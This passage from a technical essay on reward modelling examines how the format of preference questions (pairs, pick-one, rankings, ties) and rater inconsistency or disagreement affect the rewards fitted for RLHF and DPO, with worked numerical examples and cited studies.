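where s(i, j) measures how similar i and j are, and the sum runs over the whole set, i included. Three identical replies each get a third of their usual weight, so the Oppenheimer example gives +0.85 again. The rule needs a measure of similarity and a bandwidth, the distance within which two options count as similar. If the bandwidth is tiny, each reply resembles only itself. If it is huge, all replies are equally crowded. Either way the weights cancel and the ordinary logit returns. The similarity also has to concern what raters care about. "Oppenheimer won" and "Oppenheimer never won" share most of their words, and treating them as duplicates would be a serious mistake.

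For pair data, Procaccia and colleagues similarly weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so near-duplicates split one weight. With this weighting, the rewards in the Paris example stayed roughly the same after the researchers added the near-duplicates. Their proof assumes many comparisons of every pair, which real datasets lack, and they suggest grouping similar responses first.

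All of these corrections assume that similar options take votes from each other. None of them can explain why Eickhoff's workers chose B more often beside a similar but worse document than beside an unrelated one. LESS predicts the opposite, because the similar document would lower B's weight. If similar replies increase each other's votes, a developer who corrects for vote-splitting will make the estimates worse.

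### Changing the questions or the answers

Another option is to remove near-duplicates before raters see them. In the Oppenheimer example, this leaves one reply of each kind, so the task becomes a pair question. The developer has to choose a similarity threshold, and a strict filter will discard useful comparisons. For example, it may remove one of two replies that differ only in one wrong figure, although a reward model needs to learn which is better. A developer can keep such replies for pair questions and leave them out of larger sets.

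Developers can also ask the model for varied responses. Zhang and colleagues told a single model to write four responses that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. In their training experiments, this method worked much better than independent samples from 21 models. But raters then judge responses that the model would rarely write unprompted.

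Xu and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that developers could convert choices from larger sets into pairs. This doesn't help when raters pick only one reply. A rater who prefers informative replies picks one of the three informative replies, which implies one win over the concise reply. A rater who prefers concise replies picks the concise one, which implies three wins over informative replies. Of 100 raters, the 70 who prefer informative replies produce 70 wins for them, and the 30 who prefer concise replies produce 90. The fitted difference is therefore ln(70/90), the same −0.25 as before.

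Richer answers do help. The table shows the reward difference each format would give in this example with unlimited data, if each rater always prefers one of the two kinds of reply and orders replies of the same kind at random.

| Question | Fit to the full answer | Fit to the implied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| Pick-one of four | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Best-worst of four | +1.43 | +0.85 |
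| Ranking of four | +1.37 | +0.85 |

Fitting rankings or best-worst answers with the full likelihood produces the opposite error to fitting pick-one answers. The Plackett-Luce model treats each informative reply ranked above the concise one as separate evidence, so it would score informative replies higher as soon as 41% of raters preferred them. Splitting the answers into pairs removes this error because both types of rater contribute three comparisons between an informative reply and the concise one. This method needs no measure of similarity and loses little precision when raters do follow Plackett-Luce.

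Splitting a ranking into pairs can't undo an attraction effect or the influence of replies that agree with each other. If a worse version of A makes raters think better of A, they will rank A higher, and the pairs taken from the ranking will reflect that change. To check for this, a developer can show other raters only two of the responses and compare the win rates with those from the rankings.

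## Whether a single rater has a stable utility to report

A rater may choose differently when shown the same responses again. To test whether random error around a fixed V explains this, a developer can repeat questions and check whether the rater's choices among three responses are consistent with each other.

### Repeated answers and cycles

Test-retest agreement is the share of questions that a rater answers the same way on two occasions. If errors are independent, a rater who picks A over B with probability p each time gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 68% at p = 0.8 and close to 50% when the two options have nearly equal utility, so low agreement alone doesn't rule out a stable utility.

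Weak stochastic transitivity requires that, for any three responses A, B and C, a rater who picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also picks A over C at least half the time. A rater whose choices reflect fixed utilities plus independent errors from one distribution always satisfies this condition.

Raheja and Pochhi suggest that people violate transitivity when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose a rater picks whichever response is better on more attributes. A ranks first on accuracy, second on brevity and third on tone. B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. A then beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on brevity and tone. The table compares this rater, who also makes some slips, with two raters who have fixed utilities.

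| How the rater judges | A over B | B over C | C over A | Chance of a cycle from one answer per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 | 62% | 62% | 27% | 21% |
| Three equal utilities | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Counts the attributes, with slips | 80% | 80% | 80% | 52% |

One cycle is weak evidence that a rater violates transitivity, because a rater with fixed utilities produces one about a fifth of the time in this example. To show that the last rater violates transitivity, a developer would need about a dozen independent answers to each pair, but the rater might start to remember their earlier answers.

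*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The paper states that all random utility models satisfy this condition, but that is true only with fixed utilities and independent, identically distributed errors. A rater who draws a whole preference order for each choice can produce the two-to-one cycle from the first section. Even then, each order can include at most two of the three preferences in the cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), so their shares can't add up to more than 200%. The shares for the rater in the last row add up to 240%, which exceeds this limit.

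### What repeated questions have shown

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest. Participants compared two answers to each of several questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The model had written one of the two answers with access to personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had first called it "slightly better".

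With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points, and the difference between 74% and 59% is within sampling error. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changed answers may not have been reversals. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so agreement might be lower for two ordinary samples from one model.

If every pair were equally close, 68% agreement between repeated answers would mean that participants chose their preferred option 80% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1.4. But agreement would also be 68% if participants had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because all three answers would match 52% of the time under both. Four answers would all match 41% of the time under the first explanation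 and 44% under the second, so a developer would need more than 1,000 pairs to tell them apart this way.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose repeated questions as a check on raters' effort. In their model, a rater judges a question carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Even careful judgements can differ between occasions, with probability δ/2, so

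agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

When agreement is 68%, η(1 − δ) is 0.36. The rater may have been careful 36% of the time and perfectly consistent when careful, or always careful with a δ of 0.64. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small because a committed rater should know their own preferences. This assumes that most of the randomness in a dataset comes from differences between people. If a careful rater draws a fresh error each time and picks A 73% of the time, δ is 0.79. A company that assumed δ was zero would conclude that this rater was careful only 21% of the time, and might withhold a bonus from someone who was careful but had been given close pairs.

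High reliability in pooled data doesn't show that each rater has a stable utility. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in model responses, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. If 1,000 raters each pick A 60% of the time, A's share will be close to 60% in both random halves of the data, even though each rater would repeat their own answer only 52% of the time.

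Older agreement figures often compare different judges, so they are weak evidence of whether one rater is stable. *Style Over Substance* (2023) points out that a rate of about 80% between language models and crowd workers fell to about 60% when the calculation included ties and inconsistent answers. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) is a closer precedent because it had one person label the topics of news articles twice. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, a news topic is easier to identify than a preference. GPT-4o's higher consistency also doesn't mean its labels were more accurate.

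People can also be stable when judging model responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two responses were, then showed them some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. It reports that individual annotators' ratings were highly stable. Preferences may be less stable than similarity judgements because raters also have to decide how much each difference matters.

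### Swapped positions and cycles in choice data

If a rater changes their answer when two responses swap places, position may be the cause, but random error would also produce some changes. The developer therefore needs to compare how often the answer changes when the pair is repeated in the same order and when it is repeated in reverse.

In the human data used in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the responses were shown in random order and people chose the second almost exactly 50% of the time. This is evidence against an overall preference for one position, but individual raters could still have strong position preferences if some favoured the first response and others the second. All three language models in the comparison favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

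Other language models favour the first position. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), model judges kept their verdict after a swap in 64.8% of comparisons on average. They chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. Recent models were more consistent when comparing research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026). On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89.0% of its decisions after a swap and Claude Opus 4.8 kept at least 80.3%. These rates can't be used as estimates for human raters.

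The evidence on cycles also comes mainly from language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but tests transitivity in model judges rather than in people. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an overall intransitivity rate of 10.8% for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one dataset. Random error could produce a rate this high even if the model had fixed utilities.

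*Multiple latent orderings* tested whether random error was enough to explain the violations. In one example, a language model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity remained significant for every model and dataset even with the prompt and presentation order fixed. No single ranking with independent, identically distributed errors could explain them, though a mixture of rankings might. A developer would need many repeated answers from a person to run the same test on them.

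Holding the order fixed matters because position bias alone can create cycles. A rater who always picks the left-hand response produces a cycle if A appears left of B, B left of C, and C left of A. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that language models with strong position biases are more likely to have cycles in their choices.

Cycles in pooled human data may instead come from disagreement between raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, also lists near ties and subjective tasks with several defensible answers as common sources of cycles. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that create a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. This makes the data easier for a Bradley-Terry model to fit, but it may remove evidence that some raters judge in cycles.

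### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether raters have preferences before working out how to combine them. They accept that raters often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned about unfamiliar, ambiguous or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer about politics is neutral.

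Research on surveys and decisions gives three reasons to doubt that a single rater has a stable utility to report. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had answered without having an opinion, and he called such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Answers can also vary systematically with the wording of a question or the order of the options.

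Ghafouri and colleagues consider the reply that a random utility model already covers such variation. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. They agree that this is often right for constructed preferences, because the rater is weighing legitimate considerations differently each time. But they object that the model doesn't distinguish weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from choices that depend on wording and order.

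A single round of answers can't distinguish them, but repeating the questions can help. The next table shows three raters who each choose A 75% of the time. Most other raters prefer A, and it appears first in half of the questions.

| Why the rater picks A 75% of the time | Repeats the answer, same order | Repeats the answer, order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, with a fresh error each time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
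| Firm preference for A on half of the pairs, coin tosses on the rest | 75% | 75% |
| Always picks A when it comes first, tosses a coin when it comes second | 75% | 50% |

The cause of inconsistent choices matters for training. If raters choose at random because nobody prefers either response, the fitted rewards are correctly equal. But if 30% of raters choose at random while the others pick A 73% of the time, the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.67. Developers can randomise the order of responses so that a position habit doesn't favour particular ones, but randomisation can't remove the effect of wording if every rater reads the same question.

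Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored responses out of 100, and the researchers examined 44 cases in which someone scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how often raters contradict themselves. A person may also use the scale differently on different days and still prefer the same response in a direct comparison.

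In PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts. For pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request to increase power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The 16.7% figure depends on the researchers' judgement of equivalence. Another pair is about reverse-engineering an app, but only one prompt specifies that nobody will exploit it, so a rater could reasonably see a difference in harm.

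Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is directional, not just noise. The limits of the scale may explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency could then remove people with lenient but genuine views.

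A "no preference" option would let raters report non-attitudes instead of inventing an answer. In the study of personal information, 18% of the judgements that passed quality checks were ties. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

### Bringing raters closer to the model

Developers can also change the task so that raters' answers better fit the model's assumptions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a vehicle makes a delivery. Players lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared two short paths.

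The researchers tried to steer raters towards one of two ways of judging. Raters could compare the total points collected along each path, called partial return, or how far each path's decisions fell short of the best available ones, called regret. A path that collects coins while leading away from the destination can have a higher total but worse decisions.

Participants were randomly assigned to see each path's total or regret, to learn to calculate one of them, or to answer a different question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The table shows whether their choices were closer to the intended model than those of a control group.

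| Change to the task | People per group | Towards total points | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the total or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it, then switch to another game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

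Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired participants, who reported more trouble focusing than those trained on totals. In a further test, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. They asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", to make them consider where each path led as well as the points it collected. Participants instead shifted significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. The statistical tests compare individual judgements, and each group in the smaller experiments had only nine or ten people, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

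The researchers also fitted reward functions to the choices and checked how well an agent using them would play. Most of the changes helped, including those that changed only the question. However, teaching people to compare totals in the original game made their answers fit the intended model better but produced worse reward functions than the control group's choices did. A good fit to the assumed model therefore doesn't guarantee learning the right reward.

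These changes may improve the measurement or alter the preference, depending on what the developer wants to know. In the game, the researchers had told everyone what earned points, so they could separate the reward from how people judged it. Raters of text have no such agreed score. Teaching them to check facts improves the measurement if the developer wants to know which response is more accurate, but it may replace the users' standard with the developer's if the aim is to learn which response users like.

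The wording of a question can change what raters are judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket may still be a poor decision. A person can therefore prefer the winning ticket when judging outcomes and prefer not buying one when judging decisions, without being inconsistent. Likewise, a rater may find one medical answer more reassuring and another more useful. Developers should therefore not pool answers to differently worded questions as though they measured one V.

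Raters may also adjust their answers when they know what the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgement to teach a learning system the norms they wanted it to have. A developer could check whether training has shaped raters' preferences by testing whether their choices still predict which responses untrained users choose.

### When choosing and rating disagree

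A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses A over B but gives B the higher score. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Lichtenstein and Slovic, who documented such reversals in 1971. A rater might score a lively answer 5 out of 5 and a plain one 4, then choose the plain answer because seeing them side by side exposes a mistake in the lively one.

Random error can make a rater choose one response but rate the other higher, and a difference in scale between the formats can make one kind of disagreement more common. But if both formats reflect the same utilities, neither can make most raters choose response A while response B usually gets the higher rating. If this happens more than sampling error can explain, changing the format has changed the utilities.

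Suppose A wins 60% of direct choices, while B has the higher score in 60% of the cases where people rate the two differently. The choices imply a reward gap of 0.41 in A's favour, and comparisons derived from the ratings imply an equal gap in B's favour. A developer who pools equal numbers of choices and derived comparisons will get a gap of zero, as if raters were indifferent. Giving each format its own scale can't correct this, because the two gaps have opposite signs.

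To detect reversals, a developer can collect ratings and choices on separate days, or from different raters picked at random, so that one task doesn't influence the other. If reversals appear, the developer has to decide which task better matches the reward model's purpose. Separate ratings may be closer to the experience of a user who sees one answer at a time, while choices are closer to selecting the best of several drafts.

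### What larger choice sets would reveal or hide

Larger choice sets make random answers easier to notice, because two random answers are less likely to match. Suppose a rater answers 80% of questions carefully, always in the same way, and the rest at random. If the questions are repeated, the rater will contradict themselves on about 10% of pair questions, 15% of pick-one questions with four responses and 19% of rankings of four. Finding ten contradictions therefore takes fewer repeated questions with larger sets, but no less reading, since the rater would have to reread about 200 responses in pairs, 270 in pick-one questions and 210 in rankings.

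Having a rater rank the same responses again shows where their order is unstable. Developers should compare the rankings pair by pair rather than check whether they are identical, because a careful rater whose errors are independent each time will reproduce a ranking of four equally good responses only 4% of the time.

Rankings can't show cycles, because a rater who must put A, B and C in order can't report preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Best-worst questions about three responses hide cycles for the same reason. The rater who counts attributes would have to break the cycle somewhere, and the preferences implied by each answer would look transitive. A developer needs to ask about each pair separately to find cycles. If the shares of answers preferring A to B, B to C and C to A add up to more than 200%, no set of rankings can reproduce them, so rankings and pair questions must give different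 results.

Rankings also make non-attitudes more of a problem. A rater who only has a view on which of four responses is worst still has to order the other three, either at random or by a shortcut such as length. Best-worst questions require fewer judgments, but this rater would still have to pick a best response without having a preference. Allowing ties or an incomplete ranking would let the rater mark the worst response without doing either.

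Position effects are harder to control in larger sets. Showing each response in every position takes two versions of a pair question, but at least four versions of a question with four responses. A larger set also doesn't correct for a leading question or reveal when a rater chooses one response but rates another higher. Detecting those problems requires asking again with different wording or in a different format.

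## What disagreement between raters means

Raters who answer differently from one day to the next add randomness to a preference dataset, but much of the variation may come from raters whose preferences are consistent but different from each other's. A standard reward model pools their answers and fits one V to everybody. Apart from any effect on precision, asking raters to pick one option from a larger set can reveal differences between them that no number of anonymous pairwise answers would show.

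### Who wants what

Suppose a prompt has a short reply A, a medium reply B and a long reply C. On a polarised panel, half of the raters rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. On a mixed panel, all six rankings are equally common. On both panels, every rater has a fixed ranking and always answers according to it.

Both panels split 50–50 on every pair. If the developer can't link answers from the same person, the panels look identical, and a reward model gives A, B and C equal scores. When raters pick the best of all three, nobody on the polarised panel chooses B, but a third of the mixed panel does. This difference affects what the developer should build, because a setting for short or long answers would give everyone on the polarised panel their favourite but leave a third of the mixed panel without theirs.

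Three responses have six possible orders. Their shares add up to 100%, which leaves five unknowns. The three pairs supply only three numbers. A pick-one question about all three responses adds two more, and these five numbers determine every share. Anyone who prefers A to B but doesn't pick A from the full set must have C on top, so

share of C, A, B = P(A over B) − P(A best of three),

and similar subtractions give the other five orders. With 400 answers to each question, the standard error of such a share is about 3.5 percentage points. The method assumes that raters have the same preferences in both formats. If an attraction effect makes A more popular among three than in the pair, the formula gives a negative share, which is a violation of regularity.

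Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so there are 23 unknown shares of raters to estimate. Pick-one questions about every pair, every triple and the full set supply only 17 independent numbers. Suppose half of the first panel ranks the responses A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C, while half of the second panel ranks them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Every pick-one question gives the same shares on both panels, because C and D win only when neither A nor B is present, and then each gets half the votes. So the answers can't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. A best-worst question about all four responses can show this, because the people who choose A as best choose D as worst on the first panel and C as worst on the second.

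| Questions asked about every possible choice set | Numbers learned, three responses (5 unknown) | Numbers learned, four responses (23 unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 3 | 6 |
| Pick-one | 5 | 17 |
| Best-worst | 5 | 22 |
| Ranking | 5 | 23 |

A developer will rarely ask all of these questions about one prompt. To learn about raters from many prompts, the developer needs a model that relates what a rater wants in one reply to what they want in another.

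### What one answer about three responses can identify

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses a linear model of raters' utilities. Each response has known features, such as relevance and style, and each rater has private weights on those features. A rater's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features, and choices follow the logit formula. The question is whether the answers determine how the weights are distributed among raters when there are unlimited raters but each answers only once.

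Win rates from pairwise comparisons can't always distinguish raters who disagree from raters who have no preferences. Suppose half of the raters have weights θ and the other half have the opposite weights, −θ. A response that leads by g for one half trails by g for the other, so its overall win rate is ½σ(g) + ½σ(−g). This is always 50%, however strong the raters' preferences are, and it would also be 50% if they had none.

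The cause is a symmetry in the logistic function. For small g,

σ(g) = 1/2 + g/4 − g³/48 + …,

which contains only odd powers after the constant. Averaging over raters brings in the average of g and the average of g³, but not the average of g², which would show how widely raters differ. If a response instead leads two equally good rivals by g, its chance of being the best of three is

exp(g) / (exp(g) + 2) = 1/3 + 2g/9 + g²/27 + …,

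and the missing term appears. If g is 3 for half of the raters and −3 for the rest, the response wins 50% of pair questions but 47% of pick-one questions. It would win only 33% of the pick-one questions if nobody had a preference.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem, proved by Fox and colleagues in 2012, that one pick-one answer per rater is enough to determine the distribution of weights under four conditions. The choice sets must contain at least three responses, and the responses' features must vary continuously around zero. The weights must be unrelated to the prompts and responses that a rater sees. Very large weights must be rare enough that the averages of the weights' powers determine the whole distribution, as they do for a normal or uniform distribution.

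Some of these conditions are doubtful for real data. If people write their own prompts, the prompts they see are related to what they want. The features of real replies also vary in steps, and a reward model has to learn them rather than start with a known list. Even if every condition holds, small weights may mean that a rater either cares little about the features or answers carelessly.

The "necessity" of ternary preferences in the paper's subtitle applies only when each rater gives one answer. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that pairwise comparisons can determine a rater's weights if that rater answers enough varied ones. The number of answers needed grows with the number of features, and a reward model may have thousands. Far fewer answers are enough if raters fall into a few types.

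Their algorithm, EM-DPO, assumes such types. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. EM-DPO starts with one copy of a language model for each type. It estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, then retrains each copy on all the answers, weighting each answer by the probability that its rater belongs to that copy's type. It repeats these two steps. If two types are equally common and a rater gives an answer that is 80% likely under one and 20% likely under the other, the rater has an 80% chance of belonging to the first type. After three such answers, the chance is 98%.

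One experiment tested EM-DPO on simulated people who chose phrases that matched their personality. Two of the three personality types had exactly opposite preferences, and each person answered one question. The table shows how accurately the best of the trained models predicted each type's choices.

| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
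| EM-DPO, choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding the third phrase improved results for the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the models with known types remained. The evidence is weak. If each figure is based on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, its standard error is about three points. A choice among three equally good options also carries a third more information than a choice between two, so the extra phrase would probably bring some improvement even if it did not help identify types.

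In a second simulation, based on opinion surveys from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each simulated person made 32 pairwise comparisons. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single model. Neither test used human raters, so it is still unknown whether a third response helps to separate types of real people.

### What one reward fitted to everyone recovers

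Most developers fit a single reward to pairwise choices pooled across raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt reply to a cautious one by 2 units of utility, and 40% prefer the cautious reply by 4. Average utility then favours the cautious reply by 0.4, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. But under a logistic choice model, the larger group chooses the blunt reply 88% of the time and the smaller group 2% of the time, which makes 54% overall. The fitted reward therefore favours the blunt reply by 0.14.

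The sign changes because win rates can't rise above 100%. Doubling someone's utility gap from 2 to 4 raises their chance of choosing their favourite only from 88% to 98%, so strong preferences affect win rates little more than moderate ones do. *The Sign Estimator* also finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

With more than two responses, the pooled fit ranks them by Borda count, which here is the average win rate against the sampled alternatives. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows this for DPO, building on work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, and notes that similar reasoning applies to RLHF. Its example uses summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader.

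| Summary | Utility for fans of long summaries | Utility for fans of short summaries | Utility for readers with a mild preference for medium | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but comes first, by a tiny margin, in the pooled fit.

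The Borda order also depends on which alternatives the developer samples. In another of their examples, one type of rater gives three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common second type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. The pooled fit also ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks the first response highest when that share rises to 4%. Collecting more data doesn't remove this dependence.

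Shirali and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. They estimated a utility for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. The third of the four answers won the Borda count, although no group ranked it first, and "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moderately changing how often each answer served as an alternative also changed the Borda winner. This example doesn't show how often the two methods disagree on model responses, because the researchers chose the question to illustrate the problem and inferred the groups' utilities from how many people gave each answer.

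Whether average utility is the right target is a separate question. Shirali and colleagues argue that only a weighted sum of raters' utilities gives a well-defined answer. Adding 10 to all of a rater's utilities would not change their answers or the order of the sums, but it could change the order under a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. However, if two people care equally but one answers at half the scale, the average gives that person half the weight, so it is defensible to give everyone roughly one vote, as Borda does. Borda's order also depends on which alternatives are sampled, which is harder to defend.

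Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous pair answers can't determine average utility in general. The power series above suggests an exception when responses can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, because the win rate for tiny gaps depends almost entirely on the average gap. If the blunt and cautious replies were made more alike until every gap was a tenth as large, the blunt one would win 49.0% of the time, which is on the correct side of 50%. But a developer would need about 11,000 answers for that result to differ from 50% by twice its standard error.

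### Ties that a forced choice hides

Other papers use "ternary" for something different: a pair question with three possible labels, namely a win, a loss or a tie. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, train language models on such labels. They use a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, in which a rater reports a preference only if the utility gap, errors included, exceeds a threshold α:

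P(A over B) = σ(V(A) − V(B) − α).

The formula for the chance of preferring B is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If α is 0.5 and the responses are equally good, raters prefer each one 38% of the time and call a tie 24% of the time. Training on a tie moves the two rewards closer together, whereas training on a forced choice pushes them apart.

Tie labels can help distinguish disagreement from indifference. In this model, raters who split evenly between gaps of 3 and −3 would report ties 5% of the time, compared with 24% for raters who see no difference. But tie labels would not distinguish the polarised panel from the mixed one, because everyone on both panels has a firm order and would never report a tie. A tie button therefore provides different information from a third response.

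Guo and colleagues report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO. They based ties on equal quality scores from GPT-4, not on people's judgments. In one example, both replies correctly name ballet as Ninette de Valois's profession, but one adds "Confidence: 95%". GPT-4 gave both 8.5, though some readers might like the added confidence statement and others might find it irritating. Treating equal scores as a tie would hide that disagreement.

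*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how much a forced choice conceals without assuming a logit model. It codes an answer as 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for no preference, and defines three quantities for each question. The direction μ is the average answer. Lasting disagreement τ is the variance, across raters, of each rater's average answer. The hidden-tie share α (not a threshold here) is the share of answers that express no preference. If raters without a preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose, A's win rate is (1 + μ)/2, so forced choices determine μ but only put bounds on τ and α.

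These limits are wide. If A wins 73% of the time, μ is 0.46, but the share of hidden ties could be anywhere from 0% to 54%, and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.79. A 50–50 split could come from raters who firmly disagree with each other, raters who change their minds each time, or raters who have no preference.

A developer can determine τ by asking the same raters again, because τ is twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater contradicts themselves. With a 73–27 split, two raters disagree 39% of the time. If individual raters contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 0.39, about half of its maximum. A tie button determines α directly. The developer needs both repeated questions and a tie button to know all three quantities.

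Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this on simulated questions for which the right response was to average out noise, to personalise, or to ask for more information. With forced choices alone, a decision rule did little better than chance. With repeated answers, it could identify the questions that needed personalisation, and with tie answers, it could identify those that needed more information. It reliably identified all three kinds only when it had both repeated answers and tie answers.

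With real raters, these measurements can overestimate τ. People who remember their first answer will repeat it, and people who have no preference but always break ties in favour of the longer reply will also give the same answer twice. Reducing the standard error of τ to about 0.1 for a single question could take 100 raters who each answer it twice, so a developer would have to pool similar questions.

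### Other sources of the missing information

On each of the panels below, every pair splits 50–50. An indifferent panel joins the two from the start of the section.

| Extra information | Polarised panel | Mixed panel | Indifferent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who pick B as the best of three | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Share who contradict themselves when a pair is repeated | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Share who use a tie button | 0% | 0% | 100% |
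| Among raters who chose A over B, share who also choose B over C | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Time needed to decide | Short | Short | Long |

Distinguishing all three panels requires linking each rater's answers to different pairs. Linking them takes an identifier for each rater, which can be a code rather than a name, and at least two related questions per person. Developers who already keep such identifiers may learn more from giving each rater related questions than from adding a third response.

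Rater information can also help recover average utility. Shirali and colleagues design an approximate correction to DPO for data in which every answer comes with another from the same person. An exact method exists if a developer has an answer to every question from every type of rater. The log odds of unanimous votes for A against unanimous votes for B equal the sum of the types' utility gaps. For two types with gaps of 2 and −4, both choose A 1.6% of the time and both choose B 11.7% of the time. The logarithm of that ratio is −2, the sum of the two gaps. But the types disagree the other 87% of the time, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that trains the language model directly can use those answers and still guarantee the right result. A developer who wants to use them has to fit a separate reward model for each type.

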